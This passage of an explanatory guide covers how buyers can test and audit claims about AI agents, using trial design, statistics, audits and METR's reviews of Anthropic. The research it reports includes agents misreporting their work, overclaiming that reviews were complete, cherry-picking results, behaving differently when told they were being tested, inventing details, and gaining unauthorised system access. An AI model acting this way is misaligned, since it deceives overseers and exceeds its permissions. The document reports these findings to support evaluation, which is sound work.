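Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies that run automated cars to report crashes, and the regulators publish the reports. Waymo writes its own reports, but a serious crash usually leaves police and insurance records too. The company also publishes its mileage and the data behind its comparison.

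The comparison with human drivers needs the most scrutiny. Nobody assigned journeys at random to Waymo's cars and to people, so the company has to estimate how often humans would have crashed on the same roads. People also don't report every minor crash. But Waymo would have to have overestimated the human crash rate by a factor of about 5.6 (1 ÷ 0.18) for the advantage to disappear, so an outsider could find several faults in the estimate and still conclude that the cars crash less.

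A crash count can also miss dangerous behaviour. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several of them entered a construction closure. The company said there were no collisions or injuries, so the incident would not appear in its injury statistics, and a regulator relying only on those would have had no reason to act.

The crash data are public largely because the law requires it. Waymo didn't reveal how many rides needed remote help, and nothing required it to. Most vendors of office agents don't have to publish their errors either. A vendor whose agent sends wrong refunds at 200 shops may know about every error, while each shop knows only about its own. Shops could ask in their contracts for a monthly count of serious errors across all customers. They would then learn about errors at other shops, much as doctors can learn about side effects in patients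 they have never met.

### Who has to prove it

Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to provide substantial evidence that a drug works before they sell it. If the evidence is poor, the FDA keeps the drug off the market without having to prove that it doesn't work. A company can generally sell an AI customer service agent without anyone's approval.

The FTC's policy on advertising substantiation requires an advertiser to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the claim, the cost of testing it, and the harm if it is false, among other things. If an advertisement states how much evidence there is, for example "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much. Unlike with a new drug, nobody checks the evidence before the advertisement appears. The FTC has to notice the claim, investigate and bring a case.

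In September 2024, the FTC announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC also objected to the claim that the service could check a small business's website for breaches of the law using only the customer's email address.

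For its main charge, the FTC only had to allege that DoNotPay lacked adequate evidence for comparing its service to human lawyers. It didn't have to show that the lawyers were better. This is close to the rule for drugs, but the FTC applied it years after sales began. In January 2025, the commissioners voted 5–0 to approve a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has the evidence.

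Air AI's customers had even less to gain from a case brought afterwards. MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026) dates the FTC's settlement with the company to 24 March 2026. The settlement bars the operators from making earnings claims without adequate evidence and requires them to pay $50,000, a fifth of what some individual customers allegedly lost.

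The cases against Nate and Presto were about what the companies told investors, so a shop that buys a disappointing agent can't count on a similar case to get its money back.

Requiring FDA-style trials for every office agent would be excessive, because a shop can usually correct a wrong refund the next day, and years of trials would cost far more than the mistakes. But a buyer can put the burden of proof on the vendor by making payment depend on a test whose plan both sides signed in advance. Before that, the buyer can ask for a dated copy of the evidence the vendor had when it first published the claim.

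## Designing and running your own trial

A buyer who wants payment to depend on a test has to design one. Suppose a kitchenware shop is considering Tilda, the invented agent whose vendor advertises that it resolves 80% of tickets. The clothing shop's records from June are useful, but they cover another shop's customers. The kitchenware shop can learn more by taking a sample of its own past tickets, giving them to Tilda, and checking how it handles them.

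### Drawing the tickets

The shop lists every ticket it received in the last three months, including the ones that took staff a week, and has a computer pick 200 at random. A vendor would be tempted to choose easy tickets, and a manager would tend to choose the strange ones because they are easier to remember. A random sample includes each kind of ticket in roughly its true proportion, so the agent's success rate in the trial estimates its success rate at work.

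The shop needs to sample rare but expensive tickets separately. If 1% of tickets involve suspected fraud, a sample of 200 will contain about two. The shop can draw another 30 from the fraud tickets, but it should report those results separately so they don't distort the overall rate.

The vendor needs some past tickets to set Tilda up. The shop should hand over older ones and hold back the last three months for the test. It should also check that no customer's complaint spans both periods, because the set-up files might then contain the answer to a test ticket.

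Tilda also needs a copy of the shop's systems as they were when each customer wrote. Otherwise the order record may already show the refund that staff sent, and Tilda could read the right answer from it. When Tilda asks the customer a question, an employee who knows the facts of the ticket can reply for the customer.

The tickets should look like ordinary work, without customers named "Test". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the same line hardly changed the behaviour of the previous version, Fable 5.1. Still, leaving out hints that the task is a test takes a buyer almost no effort.

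### Settling the terms

The shop and the vendor sign a plan before the trial begins, for the same reason that drug companies pre-register theirs. The pass mark should depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose a ticket takes an employee eight minutes at $30 an hour, which comes to $4. Tilda charges $0.90, so each ticket it closes correctly saves $3.10. The shop estimates that a wrong outcome costs $25 in fees, corrections and apologies, or $21 more than having staff handle the ticket. If Tilda gets a share *p* of its tickets right, it breaks even when

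3.10*p* = 21(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 87%. One wrong outcome cancels the savings from about seven right ones. The calculation is slightly harsh on Tilda because it assumes that staff never make mistakes.

Tilda can be right much less often and still break even if an employee approves each reply before it goes out. Checking a draft takes two minutes, or $1, which brings the cost of a correct draft to $1.90 and the saving to $2.10. A wrong draft wastes $1.90, because the employee then has to do the job from scratch. Tilda therefore breaks even when 1.90 ÷ (2.10 + 1.90), or about 48%, of its drafts are correct. This assumes that the employee notices every wrong draft, which the shop can test by including a few deliberately wrong ones.

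The plan also needs a rule for counting awkward cases, such as a crash, a customer who stops replying, or a ticket that Tilda closes by marking it as a duplicate. Such a rule can change the result greatly. When METR (2026) estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, it got about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

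Next, the shop chooses what to compare Tilda with. Its own staff are the obvious choice, because the shop already has their answers to the same 200 tickets. For delivery questions, the tracking page on the shop's website may be a better comparison, since Tilda adds little if it only repeats what customers can read there. A shop that has already decided to buy an agent should give the same tickets to a rival agent.

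When people will work alongside the agent, the buyer can randomly assign them to one of the two products being compared. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, a requirement that had put programmers off METR's earlier trial. But everyone did the same task, so the time savings might be quite different for other work.

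The vendor must agree not to change Tilda's model, harness or instructions until the trial ends. The log should also record which model answered each request. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging test on which Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in July 2026. A new safety filter had sent nine of the twelve tasks to another model, and the benchmark scored those nine as zero. The low score was a poor measure of Fable 5's ability, but the same filter would have affected a customer with similar work.

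Someone at the shop, not the vendor, should record the time, reason and length of every intervention, as well as fees and the hours staff spent on set-up.

### How many tickets are enough

Answer.AI's trial of Devin had 3 successes in 20 tasks, a rate of 15%. A different 20 tasks would probably have given a different rate, and a confidence interval shows how far off the 15% might be. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If *p̂* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks, its two ends are

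[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Devin, this gives about 5% to 36%. If many people ran trials like this and calculated intervals in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The formula treats the tasks as a random draw, however. Answer.AI's team chose its own, so the interval doesn't allow for the possibility that those tasks were unusually hard.

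A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Tilda handles 30 refunds without an error. The highest failure rate *f* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time comes from

(1 − *f*)³⁰ = 0.05

so *f* is about 9.5%. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, which gives 10%. Even 200 clean tickets would allow a failure rate of 1.5%, and the shop would need about 3,000 to show that Tilda pays the wrong customer less than once in 1,000 refunds. No buyer will run a trial that long, so for rare disasters it makes more sense to cap the size of refunds and keep counting errors after launch.

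To check a vendor's claim, the shop needs enough tickets to tell the claimed rate *p*₀ from a disappointing true rate *p*₁. The usual approximation is

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of rejecting a true claim to about 5%, counting surprises in both directions. The 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of catching the disappointing agent, which statisticians call its power. For a claimed 80% and a true 60%, the formula gives

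*n* = (0.784 + 0.412)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 36

The shop would then reject the claim if Tilda got 24 or fewer of the 36 tickets right. An agent that really did get 80% of tickets right in the long run would score that low about 4% of the time.

| Vendor's claim | True rate the buyer wants to detect | Tickets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |
| 95% | 90% | 185 |

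Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tickets, so a small trial can expose a wild exaggeration but not a mild one.

If Tilda and staff handle different tickets, comparing them takes more tickets because both success rates are uncertain. Telling 80% from 60% would take 82 tickets per side. Giving both sides the same tickets usually helps, since a hard ticket is then hard for both. The comparison then depends only on the tickets that exactly one side got right. Suppose there are 25 of these, and staff got 18 of them right. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the shop would have fair evidence that staff do better.

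### Running the same ticket again

If a buyer is short of tickets, running each one five times adds less information than five times as many tickets would, because an agent that gets a ticket wrong once will often get it wrong again. The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures this tendency. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if the agent always gets the same result on the same ticket, and 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new ticket.

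For *m* tickets with *k* runs each, the number of independent trials they are worth is

*mk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With 36 tickets, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 180 ÷ 3.4, or about 53. More runs of the same 36 tickets could never raise it above 36 ÷ 0.6, or 60. Running 180 different tickets once each would cost about the same in fees and give an effective sample size of 180.

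A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, but correlations vary. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), which tested software that checks an agent's actions in advance, the correlation on retail tasks ranged from 0 to 0.60. At 0.60, 31 cases gave only as much information as 21 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports a more extreme example from programming. The study ran 36 tasks 13 times each. For one combination of model and measure, the divisor in the formula was 12.4, so 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one. The researchers had calculated in advance how many runs they needed, but not how many tasks, and had to abandon their original estimate of the study's power.

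### Measuring reliability

Repeats are still worth running on part of the sample, because they show whether Tilda treats identical requests alike. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. A customer who is denied the refund has good reason to complain.

The study has twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, using 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps.

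**Consistency.** The measure of consistent outcomes is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. Three approvals out of five score (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

Two agents could both succeed 60% of the time. One always handles the same six tickets out of ten and fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other succeeds on three runs out of five on every ticket, so it scores 0.04. The shop could use the first agent by sending those four kinds of ticket to staff, but it could never tell when the second was about to fail. The measure is rough with only five runs per task, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would still average 0.2.

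Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA.

**Robustness.** A robust agent still performs well when conditions change. The researchers divided each model's success rate under altered conditions by its normal success rate and capped the result at 1. If Tilda got 80% of tickets right as customers wrote them and 60% after someone reworded them, it would score 0.75.

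Rewording a request shows whether the agent understands it or depends on familiar phrases. In one study, a language model rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, particularly on the GAIA benchmark. A shop can do the same by having an employee rewrite "I would like a refund for my kettle" as "kettle came smashed, want my money back".

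Making a tool fail shows what the agent does when it doesn't know whether an action worked. Suppose the payment system sends a refund but times out before confirming it. Tilda might check whether the refund went through, send it again, or tell the customer that everything is fine. The shop has to look in the payment records to find out which of these Tilda did.

In the study, most models coped well with failing tools and changes in data format, but the test was probably too gentle. The researchers set 20% of calls to fail, though according to the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retried each failed call up to three times. By those figures, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent. A buyer should include some failures that last, such as a payment system that stays down for an hour.

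**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. A shop that wants Tilda to pass doubtful tickets to staff needs more than calibration. If Tilda succeeds on 70% of tickets and rates every one at 70, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tickets to check. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is whether an agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures.

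Calibration has improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were modestly useful for choosing which results to trust, and most models' scores were no better than chance. A shop shouldn't rely on an agent's stated confidence until it has compared that confidence with the graded results.

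**Safety.** The researchers used a language model to look for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check, and to rate how much harm each could do. They multiplied the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracted the result from 1. Newer models broke the rules much less often.

The researchers kept this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves perfectly 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would score 0.99, which looks excellent. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit. A buyer can do the same by listing errors that disqualify an agent however well it does otherwise.

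The exact scores may not carry over to another product, because the researchers used one harness per benchmark. The measures are easy to reuse. The shop could take 30 of its 200 tickets, run each five times as written and once reworded, and repeat them with the payment system failing.

### Grading the finished work

Graders should judge the shop's records and the messages customers received, without knowing whether Tilda or an employee produced them. Staff make mistakes too, so what they did at the time is a poor answer key. Two people should work out the right outcome from the shop's policy, and a third can settle any disagreement. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Models scored significantly higher on the 26 tasks, so some of their earlier failures had resulted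 from errors in the benchmark.

A language model can help grade a large trial, but asking it the same question many times does not replace a second opinion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. A model that misreads the refund policy once will probably misread it every time. Human graders should score a random part of the sample and check how often the model agrees with them.

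### Work that is too long to repeat

Some buyers want an agent to carry out a whole project but can try it only once. Kapoor and colleagues faced this problem when they had an agent build an iPhone app for the first experiment in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw harness and gave it a Mac and the necessary accounts. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a simple breathing-exercise app, wrote and published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review.

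The researchers judged only one of the five interventions avoidable, the one over the misplaced login details. They blamed another on a crash in the harness, and they acknowledge that this was a judgement call. A buyer might well count that intervention against the agent, because a customer who buys the agent also gets the harness and would be affected by its crashes.

The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest over ten days, checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being prompted, it found a cheaper way to check and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. A buyer who had budgeted only for building and submission would have underestimated the total by a factor of 40. The $1,000 excludes about eight hours of people's time and $50 of model use for the set-up.

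The researchers think their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the phone number, which was visible only in the logs. They had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. A buyer should count interventions without telling the agent that they affect its score.

Apple's approval was not much of a quality check either. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors.

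Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for tests of this kind:

- **Say what the test measures**, and what would follow from a success.
- **Record interventions**, including when, why and how people stepped in.
- **Study the logs and publish them**, so that others can check the conclusions.
- **Watch the run as it happens**, for example with a second agent that flags anything odd. Nobody noticed the phone number until later.
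- **Do a dry run first.** The researchers did two, which stopped short of submitting the app, and fixed several faults in their set-up.
- **Report the cost** along with the result.

Apple raised no substantive objections to the app, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

A long project also needs expert graders, and the best ones may be the people who have already done the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model in a different harness failed the same way, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result.

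A company can copy this method with a project it finished recently and never made public. The graders will know that an agent did the work, and they may prefer their own approach, so they should write down the criteria for a good result before they see the agent's work.

### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

Agents usually finish a job by writing a summary of what they did. A buyer can use the summary to find the work, but should grade the work directly.

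*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how slowly it ran. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

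Both write-ups implied success. When the agents got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a better score. Fable 5's own notes described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The agents were cherry-picking, as a vendor does when it shows only the best of many takes. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. They described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little, or that other people had already invented them. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves, and a buyer should include the cost of such checks in the price of the agent.

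The problem also occurs outside research. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. The study used the agents' logs to check which files they had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

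The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. The study did not try to establish whether any agent meant to deceive, and a buyer doesn't need to know. A shop can use planted defects too, by adding a few invented tickets with a known trap, such as an order number that belongs to another customer, and reporting those results separately from the random sample.

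*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary programming work. Of 435 reports from real sessions, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, the most common fault was overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables, but its new code skipped every instruction for creating a table. The user found out only when the same errors came back.

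Yang and colleagues also built a tool that compares an agent's report with its log. It was considerably better at spotting unfaithful reports than the same language model when simply asked to find them. Such a tool could help a buyer decide which reports to examine first, but only if the vendor hands over the logs. The shop can check refunds more simply, by looking in the payment system when Tilda writes "I've refunded your kettle".

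### Deciding about Tilda

The kitchenware shop runs its 200 tickets (the results here are invented). Tilda closes 130 and passes 70 to staff. The graders find that 115 of the 130 have the right outcome, or 88%. That is just above the 87% Tilda needs to break even when it works alone, but the 95% interval runs from 82% to 93%, so the overall rate can't show whether Tilda meets that threshold.

The signed plan had divided the tickets into four kinds and set a rule for each. Tilda may handle a kind alone if the lower end of its interval is above 87% and Tilda has made no serious error, such as paying the wrong customer. It may draft replies for approval if the lower end is above 48%. Otherwise, staff will keep handling those tickets. With four intervals, there is about a 19% chance that at least one does not contain the true rate, so the shop will keep grading a random sample of tickets after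 the launch.

| Kind of ticket | Closed by Tilda | Right outcome | 95% interval | Staff right on the same tickets | Serious errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 70 | 69 | 92% to 99.7% | 69 | 0 | Tilda works alone |
| Returns | 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% | 29 | 0 | Tilda drafts, an employee approves |
| Refunds | 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 19 | 1 | Tilda drafts, an employee approves |
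| Warranty claims | 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% | 9 | 0 | Staff only |

Having staff handle all 200 tickets would have cost $800. If Tilda had closed its 130 tickets alone, the shop would have saved about $42, because the 15 wrong outcomes would have offset most of the gain. Under the decisions in the table, the shop would save about $266 before set-up costs, with Tilda working alone on 35% of the tickets.

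## Auditing with access to the vendor's systems and records

The kitchenware shop could grade Tilda's work because it had its own tickets and payment records. But it couldn't tell whether the vendor's people were quietly correcting Tilda's replies, or whether Tilda had done badly in trials at other shops. Finding that out requires an audit, in which an outsider examines a claim with access to the vendor's non-public systems, records or staff.

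### What outsiders cannot check

| Vendor's claim | What an auditor needs | How the vendor could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| "We filmed this in one take" | Logs of every run in the weeks before filming, and the computing bills | Staff practised on an account the auditor doesn't know about |
| "Fewer than 2% of refunds go wrong" | Logs and payment records for all customers, including abandoned runs | The vendor counts only the errors that customers report |
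| "No people involved" | Contractors' invoices, work rosters, and interviews with the people on them | A contractor's staff work in a system that keeps no log |
| "Our next model can already do this" | Supervised use of the unreleased model, and its earlier test results | The vendor suggests the tasks that suit it best |
| "Customers get the agent we tested" | Version records for the model, harness and instructions, and an ordinary customer account | The vendor changes the agent after the audit |

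Internal records can settle questions that even well-designed outside tests can't. An auditor who saw the Presto executive's warning or Nate's automation dashboard would have needed only an afternoon to check that company's claims. The investor's test purchase through Nate's app didn't show whether Nate's claims were true.

Unreleased models can also change a conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but he thinks that argument fails when the internal models are included.

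### The audit in order

1. **Agree on the claims.** The auditor and vendor fill in a claim sheet that names the product, the version and the period.
2. **Settle independence and publication.** Before seeing any records, the auditor discloses financial and personal ties to the vendor, and both sides sign terms on who may change or block the report.
3. **Arrange access.** The vendor provides accounts, records and a list of staff, with rules for protecting secrets.
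4. **List every run.** The auditor checks the vendor's list against a record the vendor didn't write for the audit, such as a bill.
5. **Draw a sample.** A computer picks the logs, and the auditor reads them alongside the finished work.
6. **Interview staff.** The auditor talks to engineers, operators and contractors without their managers.
7. **Test the product on sale.** The auditor buys an ordinary account and repeats some of the tasks, to see whether customers get the same agent.
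8. **Let the vendor reply.** The vendor may correct facts but not conclusions.
9. **Publish.** The report gives the conditions under which its findings hold, and the changes that would make them out of date.

Honest vendors can get step 4 wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

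Suppose a vendor gives an auditor a list of 5,000 refund runs, but its language model provider has billed it for 5,900. The other 900 may be harmless tests or failures that someone deleted, and the auditor can't tell which by sampling from the 5,000.

Once the list is complete, the sample can be fairly small. If people secretly helped with 5% of runs, a random sample of 60 logs has a 95% chance of including at least one of those runs (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor still has to recognise the help, and a log shows it only if the harness recorded what people did. The interviews and invoices matter because they can reveal help that the logs don't show.

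### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from reading a vendor's own report to spending months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper covers safety and security claims by companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | How much confidence it gives | Feasible now? |
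|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly supports findings about one system | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | Also covers risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across systems and internal processes | Higher, but not enough to exclude serious deception | No |
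| AAL-4 | The deepest checks of the four | Rules out deception large enough to matter | No |

METR's work gives a rough idea of how long an audit with deep access takes. Its *Updates* list two tests, each lasting three weeks, of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and both tests revealed new weaknesses. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, described below, took eleven weeks.

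The table implies that no audit available today can rule out a determined fraud. If Saniger had hired an auditor who relied on what Nate's managers provided, the auditor might have received the same answers as the investors. Lower-level audits are better at catching loose definitions, forgotten records and wishful reporting, which are probably more common than fraud.

Much of the proposal also applies to capability claims. An auditor checking Tilda's 80% would need independence, access to non-public records and freedom to choose the measures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that freedom over "simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Their advice on continuous monitoring applies even more strongly to agents. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the vendor has changed the model.

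The proposed audits would also cover model theft, misuse for cyberattacks, harms such as addiction to AI, and how the whole company makes decisions. A shop that wants to know how often refunds go wrong doesn't need most of this, though it should care about security if the agent can spend its money.

A capability claim is also easier to audit than a claim about catastrophic risk. An auditor can use existing methods to check whether $40 reached the right customer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a personal essay, METR researcher Cotra (2026) worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" risk before the science can support it. She argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that could be clearly refuted, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

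### Confidentiality, cost and false comfort

Vendors often have good reasons not to publish everything outsiders would need to check their claims without an audit. A refund agent's logs, for example, contain customers' names and addresses, and its instructions might show a fraudster which requests skip human review. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details of AI systems are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so outsiders need someone they trust to read them. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public could then get a summary, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report.

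Access to a vendor's systems and records makes the auditor a target for thieves. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of secrecy and using code names for unreleased models. Attackers still stole a key to METR's account for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. It is reasonable for a vendor to worry about leaks, and it can address this worry by keeping the records on its own machines and letting the auditor examine them there.

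Cost is a bigger obstacle for ordinary buyers. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. At an assumed $5,000 a week, that comes to about $140,000. The kitchenware shop expects to save $1.33 a ticket with Tilda, so paying for such an audit would take the savings from more than 100,000 tickets. An audit of one office agent should be much smaller, and even at this price, 200 shops sharing the bill would pay about $700 each. It therefore makes more sense for a vendor, an insurer or a trade association to commission one audit for everyone than for each customer to pay for its own.

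An audit can also reassure people more than it should, since a vendor can advertise it without mentioning what the auditor concluded. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to audit them. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, and would benefit if demand grew. That is a reason to examine the proposals closely, though people who have done assessments are also the most likely to know how they go wrong.

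### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part of the August 2026 report about models acting against their makers' intentions. The reviewers read the internal version and nothing else, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

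Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them after they saw examples left out of the public version than it did from the public evidence alone.

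Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they adjusted some wording after Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions. However, part of the review rested on examples that were withheld from readers.

This case also shows how easily an accurate statement could falsely reassure people. An advertisement that read "Independent reviewers agree that the risk is low" would be true, but readers could not tell from it what the reviewers thought of the evidence.

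### The November assessment

In the second case, METR examined much more than a report. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders can hardly observe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR also saw internal figures on training, computing, headcount and AI use, along with test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

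METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

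Anthropic had made a narrower statement in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's public report as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

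The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2, and readers couldn't tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Finding this problem required comparing the public and private versions, which an outsider could not do. Any auditor of an agent can similarly compare a vendor's advertisement with its internal reports.

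The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration of this kind. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

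### Relying on evidence that nobody else can see

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up its rivals' work. That reason is believable, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of what had worked, but outsiders cannot check it because they cannot see what was removed.

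In return, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are.

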